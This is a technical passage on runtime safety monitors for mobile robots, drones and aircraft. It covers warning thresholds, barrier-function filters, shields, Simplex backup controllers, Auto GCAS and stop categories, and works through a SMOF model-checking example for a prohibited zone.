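The added terms are the distance an obstacle can cover while the robot reacts and stops. An operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway during a mission, so Masson's model only has to allow for pedestrians walking at about 5 kilometres per hour. With the assumed values, the 4MOB needs up to 1.85 seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it covers 2.57 metres in that time, which raises the threshold from 1.64 to 4.21 metres.

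In tight spaces this can slow a robot almost to a halt. Mitsch and colleagues calculated speed limits for a robot passing through a doorway with an obstacle 25 centimetres away. The robot accelerates and brakes at up to 1 metre per second squared and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. It could drive at up to 0.61 metres per second if the obstacle was stationary, but only 0.12 if the obstacle could move at 1 metre per second.

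Mitsch and colleagues point out that a robot that meets passive safety can still stop where an approaching vehicle has no room to avoid it. Passive friendly safety, which they take from Maček and colleagues, also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. This adds *V*²/2*b*ₒ + *τV* to the required distance, where *b*ₒ is the obstacle's minimum braking rate and *τ* its longest reaction time.

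Suppose a van approaches the 4MOB at 30 kilometres per hour, and its driver reacts within one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Passive safety requires 17.1 metres between them, and passive friendly safety requires 32.3. For passive friendly safety, Mitsch and colleagues also had to prove that the obstacle has at least one way of stopping without a collision. The property guarantees only that the driver has room to stop, so a driver who doesn't brake can still hit the robot.

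### States that are hard to classify

Whether a state is safe, warning or catastrophic depends on the invariant. When the 4MOB is moving at close to its speed limit in the middle of an empty runway, it is in a warning state for the speed rule and a safe state for the zone rule. When it is parked half a metre from a prohibited zone, it is safe for the speed rule but in a warning state for the zone rule, because it could start moving. Rules may also divide the same measurement differently. Masson's speed rule has three speed ranges, while the collision rule depends only on whether the robot is moving. To check the rules together, Masson combines the two divisions into four ranges: stopped, moving below the margin, inside the margin, and at or above the limit.

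Like the car that brakes too late to keep its 10-metre gap, the 4MOB can also reach a state in which the rule still holds but a violation is unavoidable. At 1.4 metres per second and 0.9 metres from the zone, it needs 0.98 metres to stop, so even with the brakes fully on it would enter the zone at 0.4 metres per second. For a robot at top speed heading straight for the zone, with exact measurements, the distances divide as follows:

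| Distance to the zone | What the monitor can still do |
|---|---|
| More than 1.64 m | Permit any command until the next check |
| 0.98 to 1.64 m | Prevent entry by braking now |
| Less than 0.98 m | Reduce the speed of entry, but not prevent it |

In the three-class model, the last two rows are both warning states, although a forced stop does not work in the last one. Masson deals with this by specifying that the braking intervention is effective only if the robot has just crossed the threshold. A robot that has been driving inside the margin for some time may already be too close for braking to work. The same applies if someone switches the monitor on while the robot is moving inside the margin, so a guarantee based on this model also depends on where the robot starts.

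Mitsch and colleagues mention PassAvoid, a navigation scheme designed to keep robots out of such states, known as braking inevitable collision states. Pek and Althoff, who work on automated vehicles, note that a plan can be collision-free throughout and still end in a state where a crash is unavoidable. They therefore make each plan end in a controlled invariant set, a set of states within which the vehicle can remain indefinitely from any starting state in the set. For the 4MOB and a fixed zone, the states in which the distance to the zone is at least *v*²/2*b* form such a set, because full braking reduces the remaining distance and the required stopping distance at the same rate. These sets are much harder to find among moving traffic, because nobody knows what the other vehicles will do.

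Obstacles that appear suddenly are also a problem for the definitions. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle may be well inside the margin at the first reading, without ever having been in the safe range, because the monitor's measurement can jump even when the person moves continuously. To account for limited vision, Mitsch and colleagues add a requirement called passive orientation safety, under which the robot must always be able to stop within the area it can currently see. This protects against a stationary obstacle just beyond the edge of view, but not against someone who enters that area and walks into the robot. Their definition treats such a collision as the other party's responsibility.

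A robot should usually leave a warning state quickly, but some tasks are only possible there, such as measuring a runway lamp with a sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above it. The monitor must then let the robot stay and work while blocking any move into a catastrophic state.

### NASA's Safeguard and finer grades of danger

The monitors described so far take over at a single threshold, but NASA's Safeguard, a prototype that keeps drones out of forbidden airspace, has two. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe it in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* as a separate unit with its own positioning equipment that can be fitted to almost any small or midsize drone. Before a flight, the operator loads the limits as polygons with a floor and a ceiling. One polygon marks the region the drone must stay in, and any number of others mark regions it must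 stay out of.

The edge of each polygon is the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies a distance *D* short of it, where *D* is the farthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. Cutting the power there should therefore bring the drone down before it reaches the hard boundary. The warning boundary is farther from the hard boundary, at a distance that depends on *ρD*, where *ρ* is a factor greater than one that the operator can adjust. The terminate and warning boundaries move during the flight as the drone's speed and other conditions change.

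*D* can be large. Without wind or air resistance, a drone flying level at 15 metres per second, 120 metres above the ground, would take about 4.9 seconds to fall and would travel 74 metres horizontally in that time. With *ρ* = 1.5, the warning would come at 111 metres.

The two boundaries trigger different equipment. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues explain that the warning signal usually goes to the autopilot or another system that can steer the drone away. That system may have failed, so the terminate signal goes to a separate, high-integrity mechanism that can cut the motors or release a parachute. Safeguard's designers assume that a drone is out of control once it has crossed the terminate boundary. They verified the boundary-detection algorithms with a proof tool called PVS, which helped them find problematic polygon shapes. They also ran many randomized simulations, because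 testers could not crash large numbers of real drones.

Safeguard uses the term "warning" differently from Masson. Its terminate boundary corresponds to Masson's warning threshold, because it is the last line at which the trusted intervention still succeeds. The drone reaches Safeguard's own warning boundary earlier. The guarantee would hold without that boundary, but it gives the untrusted autopilot a chance to turn around, so that a drone that has only drifted off course isn't brought down.

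The same idea extends to more than two grades. Masson and colleagues listed "multi-margins" as future work in 2016, and LeanSafeHRC, a system for robots that work alongside people, uses four grades of risk. Each extra grade takes up space, however. Suppose the 4MOB had to complete a gentle stop, at 0.5 metres per second squared, before it reached the 1.64-metre line for a forced stop. The gentle stop needs 2.38 metres including reaction time, so it would have to begin 4.02 metres from the zone. That may be acceptable on an open airfield if it reduces forced stops, but in a corridor the robot might spend most of its time braking.

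## Interventions, from limiting a command to cutting power

When the robot enters a warning state, the monitor has to restrict the robot's next actions. The restriction can range from lowering the commanded speed to cutting power to the motors. Milder interventions let the robot continue its task, but they depend on more parts working correctly to keep it safe.

### Effects and preconditions

Masson defines an intervention by its preconditions and its effect, which is the set of transitions it removes from the model. Braking, for example, removes every step in which the speed rises to the next range. A robot inside the margin can then slow down or stay there, but it can't reach the limit.

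Engineers can rely on an intervention's effect only when its preconditions hold. A static precondition concerns the current state. For example, a lock that keeps the KUKA robot's arm from extending is useless if the arm is already out. A sequential precondition concerns the state one step earlier. Braking, for example, is sure to work only if the robot has just crossed the threshold.

Four of Masson's interventions show the pattern:

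| Intervention | Static precondition | Sequential precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | None | Speed was below the margin | Speed does not rise to the next range |
| Block the arm | Arm is folded | None | Arm does not extend |
| Restrict right turns beside a lamp | Obstacle is low, so it cannot move | None | Robot gets no closer to the obstacle on its right |
| Full stop near a prohibited zone | None | Distance was above the threshold | Platform is stationary |

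Masson separates safety actions from interlocks. A safety action changes the robot's state to bring it back to a safe one, as when braking lowers its speed. An interlock prevents a change and leaves the robot in its warning state. For example, the KUKA platform can keep driving fast indefinitely while the arm is blocked. Elevator interlocks keep the doors closed while the car is moving and keep the car still while the doors are open.

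Ideally, an intervention would remove only the transitions into a catastrophic state. For the KUKA platform inside its speed margin with the arm folded, such an intervention would forbid speeding up and extending the arm at the same time but allow either change alone. Masson considers this closer to a complex control function than to a reliable intervention, because it must control two independent quantities exactly and simultaneously. The method is therefore limited to interventions that act on one quantity, which also remove some harmless transitions.

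### Safety filters

A safety filter takes each command from the nominal controller and passes on the closest command that keeps the robot safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes control barrier functions as a widely used tool for building such filters. A barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state *x*. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If the robot moves according to *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, the filter solves this problem in every control cycle:

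minimize ‖*u* − *u*nom‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

Here *u*nom is the nominal controller's command. The left side of the constraint is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The constraint lets *h* shrink quickly far from the boundary, only slowly close to it, and not at all on it. A common choice is *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where the constant *γ* sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary.

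Suppose the 4MOB drives straight at a prohibited zone and the command *u* is its speed. Let *h* be the distance *d* to the zone. The distance shrinks at the rate *u*, so the constraint becomes −*u* ≥ −*γd*, or *u* ≤ *γd*. If the nominal command already satisfies this, the closest allowed command is the nominal command itself. Otherwise it is *γd*. The solution is therefore

*u* = min(*u*nom, *γd*)

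With *γ* = 0.5 per second and a nominal command of 1.4 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 2.8 metres from the boundary. It then limits the speed to 1 metre per second at 2 metres, and to 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre. The robot keeps slowing down and never reaches the boundary, even if the nominal controller keeps commanding full speed. If the robot drives parallel to the boundary, *h* stays constant and the filter does not change the command.

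This solution assumes that the robot reaches each commanded speed instantly. A real robot has to brake to follow the falling limit, and it brakes hardest at the start, at *γ* times its initial speed. With *γ* = 0.5 that is 0.7 metres per second squared, within the 1 metre per second squared assumed earlier for the 4MOB. With *γ* = 5, the filter would not slow the robot until it was 28 centimetres from the zone, and the robot would then have to brake at 7 metres per second squared. Because it takes 98 centimetres to stop, it would drive into the zone even though the filter was working as designed. The largest workable *γ* is about 0.71, at which the filter begins to slow the robot 1.96 metres from the zone, twice its braking distance.

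The theorem behind barrier functions holds only if, in every state of the safe set, some command within the robot's real limits satisfies the constraint. Until someone has shown this, *h* is only a candidate barrier function. Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that published work often skips this check. Assuming that the condition holds amounts to claiming that the robot is safe if a safe controller exists. Kim points out that, by this reasoning, a vehicle touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light would count as safe.

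For a robot with inertia, the usual remedy is to include the braking distance in the barrier function. If *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b* and the command is the acceleration *a*, the constraint for a robot moving towards the zone becomes

*a* ≤ −*b* + *γbh*/*v*

When *h* reaches zero, this requires full braking, which the robot can always deliver. The filter now needs a reliable speed measurement and a correct value for *b*.

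Kim also observes that many demonstrations use robots that stop when they receive a zero command, such as arms whose motors track a commanded joint speed. Simple geometric limits would keep these robots from hitting stationary obstacles. The filter in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) handles this easier case. It keeps three joints within their range by limiting their commanded speeds. With *γ* = 5, a rotating joint 0.1 radians from its limit can approach it at no more than 0.5 radians per second. Each constraint involves a single joint, so the problem reduces to a short formula per joint, and the filter runs as fast as the motor control loop. Filters are also appearing on more complicated machines. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) lists one that corrects the movements of a remotely operated G1 humanoid, using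 obstacle positions sensed by an Apple Vision Pro headset.

Researchers disagree about how smooth filters are. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* presents gradual intervention as their main advantage over switching to another controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering, meaning rapid back-and-forth changes in the command, among their drawbacks. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) describes sharp switches at the moment a constraint becomes active. In the 4MOB example, the speed command changes continuously, but the deceleration jumps from zero to 0.7 metres per second squared at 2.8 metres.

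### Shields for discrete actions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as "forward", "turn" and "brake". The monitor cannot make one of these actions slightly safer, so it has to allow or forbid each one. A component that does this is called a shield, and researchers often use one to protect a system while it learns by trial and error.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute shields from a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. The risk of an action is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.

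Suppose a robot stands on wet ground beside a prohibited zone. Driving forward takes it into the zone, turning carries a 10% chance of sliding in, and braking carries a 2% chance. With a risk threshold of 5%, only braking is allowed. A pre-shield would offer the controller only that action. A post-shield lets the controller choose any action and replaces an unsafe choice with a fallback, which can be a fixed action such as braking. If the threshold were 1%, no action would qualify, and the pre-shield would offer the least risky one.

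The threshold applies to each decision separately, so a controller that repeatedly takes actions with a 5% risk can accumulate a much higher risk over a whole mission. Pranger and Könighofer can replace the probabilities with an opponent that always makes the most harmful move, which gives worst-case protection.

The software calculates all the risks in advance, so at run time the shield only has to look them up in a table. Building the model is the difficult part, because someone has to decide which features of the world matter for safety, describe how they change, and write a function that translates sensor readings into states of the model. Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate their tool in small grid worlds, for which it generates the model automatically. A model of a real airfield is harder to generate, and errors in it make the calculated risks wrong.

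### Switching to a backup controller

Filters and shields leave the nominal controller in charge of most of the robot's motion. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor can transfer control completely to a backup controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose today as limiting a learned controller's authority, which removes the need to verify that controller fully.

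The backup has to be a different, simpler controller. Bansal and colleagues point out that copies of the same software can share design faults, so a second copy of a learned policy may fail in the same situation as the first.

The monitor decides when to switch by looking one step ahead. Let *F*(*x*, *u*) be the state that the robot will reach from *x* under command *u*, and let *C* be a set of permitted states in which the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely. The rule is:

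- if *F*(*x*, *u*nom) is in *C*, send *u*nom;
- otherwise, send the backup controller's command.

A robot that starts in *C* can never leave it, because either the monitor has checked that the nominal command leads to another state in *C*, or the backup controller is active and keeps the robot there.

For the 4MOB, the backup controller can be the brakes alone, and *C* is the set of states described earlier, from which the robot can still stop short of the zone. The switching condition can then be the rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved safe, with the same threshold of 1.64 metres at top speed. The backup controller brakes at full strength from the start, whereas a filter with a low *γ* starts braking earlier and more gently.

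Engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system, and finding *C* is usually the hardest part. They can calculate the set in advance, but for complex robots this is often intractable or yields a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup maneuver in every cycle and check that it stays within the permitted states and ends in one known to be safe, such as being at rest. This takes more computing power at run time, and the longer the simulated maneuver, the more a small error in the model can distort the result.

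*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that simulation also allows the use of an unverified backup controller. The monitor checks each trajectory the backup proposes and stores the latest one that passes. If the next proposal fails, the robot follows the stored trajectory. Masson describes an alternative, a 2015 design by Arora and colleagues in which a helicopter's safety system picks from a library of emergency trajectories computed before the flight. Engineers then have to certify the component that flies the chosen trajectory, but not the whole planner.

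A Simplex system can give the nominal controller only as much freedom as the backup controller's proven region allows. Jäger and colleagues therefore use several backup controllers for a path-following mobile robot. Their monitor builds the safe region at run time to suit the current context and can switch between backups during a recovery. In tests, the robot stayed safe with injected faults and when driven by a controller trained to imitate demonstrations.

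### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its monitor needs a backup controller that can fly. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on US F-16 fighters since 2014, uses the same arrangement as robots do, except that the nominal controller is the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* uses Auto GCAS as a leading example.

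In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The student did not respond to the cockpit warnings or to the instructor shouting over the radio from another aircraft. Auto GCAS then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

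The F-16's system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map. The recovery begins when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground profile. The only recovery maneuver is to roll to wings level, then pull up at 5 g. Engineers could verify this maneuver in advance and pilots already knew it from training, though it isn't the best escape in every situation.

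The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not begin its maneuver during aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation system reported the wrong attitude, for instance, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These conditions limit the protection, because Auto GCAS would not act if one of those subsystems failed while the pilot was unconscious.

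To avoid interfering with an alert pilot, the maneuver has to begin later than the pilot would act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable. From the results, the designers decided to count an activation as a nuisance if it came 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment at which the maneuver could still clear the ground. At the average rate of descent in the 2016 dive, an aircraft falls roughly 1,350 feet in that time. The limit mattered because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so.

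### Forced stops and the removal of power

A robot on the ground usually has a simpler backup, which is to stop. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains for the company's robot arms:

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut at once and the brakes stop the robot | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop | Off once the robot is stationary |
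| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop | On |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm slows to a stop along the path, but this requires working motors and drives (the electronics that power the motors). Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or part of the safety system has a fault.

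Many motor drives have a built-in function called safe torque off, which cuts the energy that lets a motor produce torque and prevents it from starting unexpectedly. A motor without torque can't brake, so the robot coasts until friction or a mechanical brake stops it. For a mobile robot, the margin must allow for the distance travelled while coasting or braking mechanically.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. Unlike an emergency stop, which a person has to trigger, a protective stop responds to a device such as a light curtain or laser scanner. A forced stop by a safety monitor is closer to a protective stop because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing the danger. According to the OPC Foundation, the 2011 edition already required robots to have at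 least one protective stop function that could connect to external protective devices. The normal stop is for everyday use. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, says it is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop and should not make the robot drop its load.

The two safety stops can also differ in how they stop the robot and how reliably they work. In Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, an emergency stop can use safe torque off or a controlled stop followed by a power cut. A protective stop can use either method or stop the robot with the power left on. The company rates the probability of a dangerous failure at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the emergency stop (about one in 35 million hours) and 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop (about one in 2.6 million hours). A monitor connected to the protective stop would therefore use the less reliable of the two, although both failure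 rates are very low.

The ISO standard does not settle these choices for the 4MOB. It applies to industrial robots in places closed to the public, and it excludes hazards caused by the movement of a mobile platform that carries a robot arm.

### A soft stop backed by a hard stop

Kane and Koopman's vehicle, described earlier, tries a soft stop through its own controller and makes a hard stop only if that fails. The soft stop is gentler on the machine and its load, and it doesn't have to be trusted, because the monitor keeps checking whether a hard stop is still possible and triggers one before it is too late.

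In the earlier calculation for the 4MOB, a gentle stop at 0.5 metres per second squared had to begin 4.02 metres from the zone because the threshold for the hard stop was fixed. If the monitor recalculates the threshold from the current speed, the distances for the two stops can overlap. At half the top speed, for example, the threshold falls to 0.59 metres. The gentle stop can then begin about 2.5 metres from the zone, and a robot that slows as planned comes to rest about 14 centimetres short of it without triggering the hard stop. If the controller has crashed and the robot continues at full speed, the monitor starts the hard stop 1.64 metres from the zone.

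This saves a metre and a half of usable space, but the guarantee now depends on the speed measurement as well.

### How much has to be trusted

Blunt interventions have the advantage of few parts. To cut the power, the monitor needs a switch and brakes, but no plan, route map or prediction of what people will do. The response is the same whatever the nominal controller is doing, so engineers can measure the stopping distance and estimate the failure rate of the circuit. The ISO standard includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

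Even cutting power requires some model of the robot to determine when to do it, but that model is small enough to check on a test track.

The case against them is that a stopped robot isn't doing its job, and stopping can create hazards of its own. Masson describes shutting the robot down as the main recovery action available in most cases and calls it very conservative. Ideally, the robot would continue with at least some of its tasks. Finer interventions make this possible, but they add to what has to work, beyond the measurement of the danger itself:

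| Intervention | What the nominal controller can still do | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Anything that satisfies the constraint | Model of the robot's motion, barrier function, solver |
| Shield | Choose among the allowed actions | Model of the robot and its surroundings, translation of sensor readings |
| Backup controller | Nothing until it regains control | Backup controller, safe region or simulation |
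| Controlled stop | Nothing | Drives, power supply, known stopping distance |
| Power cut | Nothing | Cut-off circuit, brakes, known stopping distance |

Safety filters can also be learned. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, trained a neural network to imitate a barrier-function filter that used the true positions of people and obstacles in a simulation. The network receives only three camera images, the robot's speed and the nominal command, and it outputs a corrected command. It reduced collisions in real environments with moving people, without a depth sensor or a map. But the network only approximates the original filter, and even that filter's margin for uncertainty about a person's movement carried no probabilistic guarantee. Kim notes that a system can succeed in a million trials and still fail in the next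 one, so a filter like this is useful but needs another safeguard behind it.

Designers can avoid part of the trade-off by backing up a fine intervention with a blunt one, as with the soft and hard stops. Suppose the 4MOB uses the filter with *γ* = 0.5, backed up by a forced stop whose threshold depends on speed. With exact measurements, the filter keeps the robot slow enough that the forced stop would trigger only about 4 centimetres from the zone, at very low speed. The robot can continue almost all its work near the zone, and the proof has to cover only the forced stop.

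This works less well when the two layers have different information about the robot's surroundings. A forced stop that relies on a plain laser scanner, which can't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, would halt the robot in situations where a filter with more information would let it pass.

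## Worked example: a prohibited zone and a monitor that can only stop

A forced stop depends on fewer parts than most other interventions, so engineers may want a monitor that can only stop the robot. Masson tried to create such a monitor to keep the 4MOB out of a prohibited zone, using SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework of LAAS-CNRS. SMOF searches for a monitor's rules automatically because writing and checking them by hand can be tedious and error-prone. With a forced stop as the only intervention, it at first found no acceptable rules.

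An engineer gives SMOF a model of one invariant, a list of interventions, and the demands that the monitor has to meet. SMOF then looks for a strategy, which assigns interventions to warning states. If *W* is the set of warning states and *I* the set of interventions, a strategy is a function

*R* : *W* → *P*(*I*)

where *P*(*I*) contains every subset of *I*. The subset for a given state can be empty, in which case the monitor does nothing there.

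### The six states and the steps between them

The model has two variables. The distance *d* to the zone is coded as 2 if the robot is beyond the warning threshold ("far"), 1 if it is in the margin ("near"), and 0 if it is inside the zone. With the values assumed for the 4MOB so far, the threshold is 1.64 metres from the zone. The speed *v* is 0 if the robot is stopped and 1 if it is moving. Masson needs the speed too because a robot driving parallel to the edge of the zone stays at a constant distance from it.

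SMOF runs on NuSMV, a model checker that starts by allowing every step between every pair of states. Three constraints then remove the impossible ones:

- *d* can change by at most one range per step.
- If *v* is 0 both before and after a step, *d* stays the same.
- No step leads out of a catastrophic state.

This leaves the following model:

| State | *d* | *v* | Class | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
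| Far, stopped | 2 | 0 | Safe | Far and stopped; far and moving; near and moving |
| Far, moving | 2 | 1 | Safe | Far or near, stopped or moving |
| Near, stopped | 1 | 0 | Warning | Near and stopped; far, near or inside, and moving |
| Near, moving | 1 | 1 | Warning | All six |
| Inside, stopped | 0 | 0 | Catastrophic | None other |
| Inside, moving | 0 | 1 | Catastrophic | None other |

The four non-catastrophic states have 17 outgoing steps, counting those that stay in the same state. Three of them violate the invariant. In one, a robot stopped near the zone starts up and drives in. In the other two, a robot moving near the zone drives in and either keeps going or stops there.

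*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) describes the next state as an "elastic future, which can be very close or far away", so a single step can cover an entire braking maneuver.

### A gap in the printed model

In the model, the forced stop sets the next value of *v* to zero. The stop's sequential precondition, that the robot was far from the zone one step earlier, applies only when the monitor switches the stop on. The stop then remains effective for as long as the monitor keeps it on.

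According to Masson, the stop also "freezes the distance" to the zone, but the constraint printed in the thesis does not quite ensure this. It holds *d* constant only if *v* is 0 both before and after the step. When the monitor stops a moving robot, *v* changes from 1 to 0, so the constraint doesn't apply and *d* can change. Read literally, the model seems to let a robot that is moving near the zone (*d* = 1, *v* = 1) end the step stopped inside it (*d* = 0, *v* = 0), even with the forced stop active, in which case no strategy would be safe.

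Machin and colleagues include every step in their safety check, so this one can't be ignored as an unlikely coincidence either. They ignore steps in which two independent variables change at once only when they check permissiveness.

Masson's results need a stronger constraint: if *v* is 0 after a step, *d* did not change during it. For example, Masson reports that a robot near the zone has no path back to the far range once the stop is active. Under the printed constraint it would have one, because a robot moving near the zone could end the step far away and stopped. The rest of this example therefore uses the stronger constraint. It removes three more steps and leaves 14:

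- far and moving → near and stopped
- near and moving → far and stopped
- near and moving → inside and stopped

The stronger constraint is reasonable if the brakes work as expected. The 4MOB still rolls forward after the monitor detects the threshold crossing, but *d* records only the range. Even from top speed, the robot stops within 1.40 metres, about 24 centimetres short of the zone and still in the near range. With this constraint, the model still captures the danger to an unmonitored robot, because a robot that rolls across the boundary and stops beyond it must first be moving inside the zone, and the model still contains that step.

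Omitting a constraint and adding one carry different risks. Machin and colleagues point out that a model with a missing constraint has too many steps. A strategy that is safe in such a model is also safe in the true one, which has fewer steps, but the permissiveness results can't be trusted. The gap in the printed model could therefore make SMOF reject a safe strategy, but not accept an unsafe one. The stronger constraint could exclude something that can really happen. If the brakes are worn or the ground is wet, the robot may roll into the zone with the stop active, and SMOF would not check that case.

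### Safety and permissiveness in temporal logic

SMOF states its requirements in computation tree logic (CTL), a notation for statements about the futures that can follow from a state. CTL combines letters in pairs. The first is A ("on every path") or E ("on at least one path"), and the second is G ("at every moment") or F ("at some moment").

| Demand | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG(¬catastrophic) | On every path, at every moment, the state is not catastrophic |
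| Universal permissiveness | AG(EF *s*), for every non-catastrophic state *s* | From every state the robot can reach, at least one path leads to *s* |
| Simple permissiveness | EF *s*, for every non-catastrophic state *s* | From the initial state, at least one path leads to *s* |

AG(EF *s*) requires only that *s* always remain reachable, even if the robot never visits it. For the prohibited zone, universal permissiveness requires all four non-catastrophic states to remain reachable from one another. For example, a robot that has entered the margin must still be able to leave the margin and drive around elsewhere.

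Simple permissiveness depends only on what the robot can do from its initial state. It therefore allows irreversible interventions, after which the robot may no longer be able to reach some states.

By default, SMOF requires universal permissiveness, which means that the robot can still reach every non-catastrophic state. The reasoning is that engineers can't list every task of a versatile robot in each model, but a robot that can still reach all these states should be able to do its work. LAAS-CNRS calls this default "very demanding" and says it is often why SMOF finds no solution.

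### How SMOF searches for a strategy

With *k* interventions and *n* warning states, there are 2ᵏⁿ possible strategies, because the monitor can use or not use each intervention in each warning state. The prohibited-zone model has one intervention and two warning states, so it has four possible strategies. Masson's larger model of the collision rule has two interventions and 94 warning states, which gives about 4 × 10⁵⁶.

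SMOF uses a method called branch and bound to avoid testing every possible strategy. It builds strategies step by step, assigning interventions to warning states, and the choices form a tree. SMOF calls NuSMV to decide whether a branch is worth exploring. If a branch can't lead to an acceptable strategy, SMOF cuts it, which eliminates every strategy on that branch. NuSMV also checks that a completed strategy is safe and permissive.

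The prohibited-zone model is small enough to search by hand:

1. Suppose the monitor does nothing when the robot is moving near the zone. The robot can then drive straight in, whatever the monitor does with a stopped robot. This cuts a branch containing two of the four strategies.
2. Suppose the monitor stops a robot that is moving near the zone but does nothing once it is stationary. The robot can start again and drive in, so this strategy is unsafe too.
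3. Suppose the monitor applies the stop in both warning states. No path now leads into the zone, so the strategy is safe, and only its permissiveness remains to be checked.

When a safety check fails, NuSMV produces a path to a catastrophic state as a counterexample. Machin and colleagues describe an interactive version of the method, in which the engineer picks a warning state on that path and chooses an intervention for it. LAAS-CNRS also tried treating the search as a game between the monitor and an adversary, but abandoned this approach because of its performance.

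If SMOF finds nothing, an acceptable strategy may still exist, depending on which version of the search the engineer ran. One version lists every acceptable strategy. Another is guaranteed to include all the minimal ones, those in which every intervention is necessary for safety. If either of these finds nothing, the model has no acceptable strategy. A third version is usually much faster but returns only some of the minimal strategies, so it can find nothing even when an acceptable strategy exists. Masson warns that it can miss every acceptable strategy when an intervention has a sequential precondition, as the forced stop does.

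This happened with the collision rule. The fast version of the search finished in four minutes without finding a strategy, and one of the more thorough versions could not finish in a realistic time. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on a simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive. The four strategies for the prohibited zone can be checked on paper, so nobody has to rely on the search there.

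### Why the robot can never leave the margin

The only safe strategy applies the forced stop in both warning states, so the monitor's rule is "if *d* = 1, stop". Far from the zone, the robot can drive freely. If it crosses the threshold, its only possible next state is stopped near the zone, and it must remain there.

The robot is deadlocked because it must drive to leave the margin, but the monitor prevents it from driving while it is there. Of the four non-catastrophic states, only "near and stopped" remains reachable from all the others. Once stopped there, the robot can't return to either of the far states or move again near the zone. The strategy therefore fails universal permissiveness, and since the other three strategies are unsafe, no strategy is both safe and universally permissive.

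The monitor keeps holding the robot after it has stopped because the nominal controller, which has just driven it towards the zone, could do so again if the robot were released. The monitor might stop it a second time, but the robot would be starting from inside the margin, so the precondition for a reliable stop would no longer be met.

This could go wrong with the earlier numbers for the 4MOB. Suppose the robot stands 24 centimetres from the zone and accelerates towards it at 0.5 metres per second squared whenever the monitor releases it. It travels 2.3 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, and another 1.1 centimetres while braking. Each restart therefore brings it about 3.4 centimetres closer, and the eighth would take it over the boundary. The model has a single range for the whole margin, so it cannot represent how much room is left, and even the first restart has to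 be classed as dangerous.

Some interventions avoid deadlock. For the 4MOB's speed limit, SMOF finds a strategy that meets both demands by braking whenever the speed is inside the margin. Braking can bring the speed back below the margin, and the robot can then carry on. The rule about lost communication uses a forced stop, but the connection can come back while the robot is standing still. Near a prohibited zone, however, the robot has to move to increase its distance from the zone, and the stop prevents it from moving.

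Universal permissiveness requires more than many robots need. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* (2018) presents a way to base the requirements on the robot's tasks instead. Masson tried this for the prohibited zone, requiring only that the robot always be able to reach some state in which it is moving and some state in which it is stopped. SMOF still found no strategy that met this much weaker requirement, because once the robot has stopped in the margin, it can't move at all.

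### What simple permissiveness accepts

Under simple permissiveness, SMOF accepts the strategy. A robot that starts stationary and far from the zone can begin to drive, cross the threshold and stop, passing through all four non-catastrophic states. EF *s* is therefore true for each of them, even though the robot can never go back.

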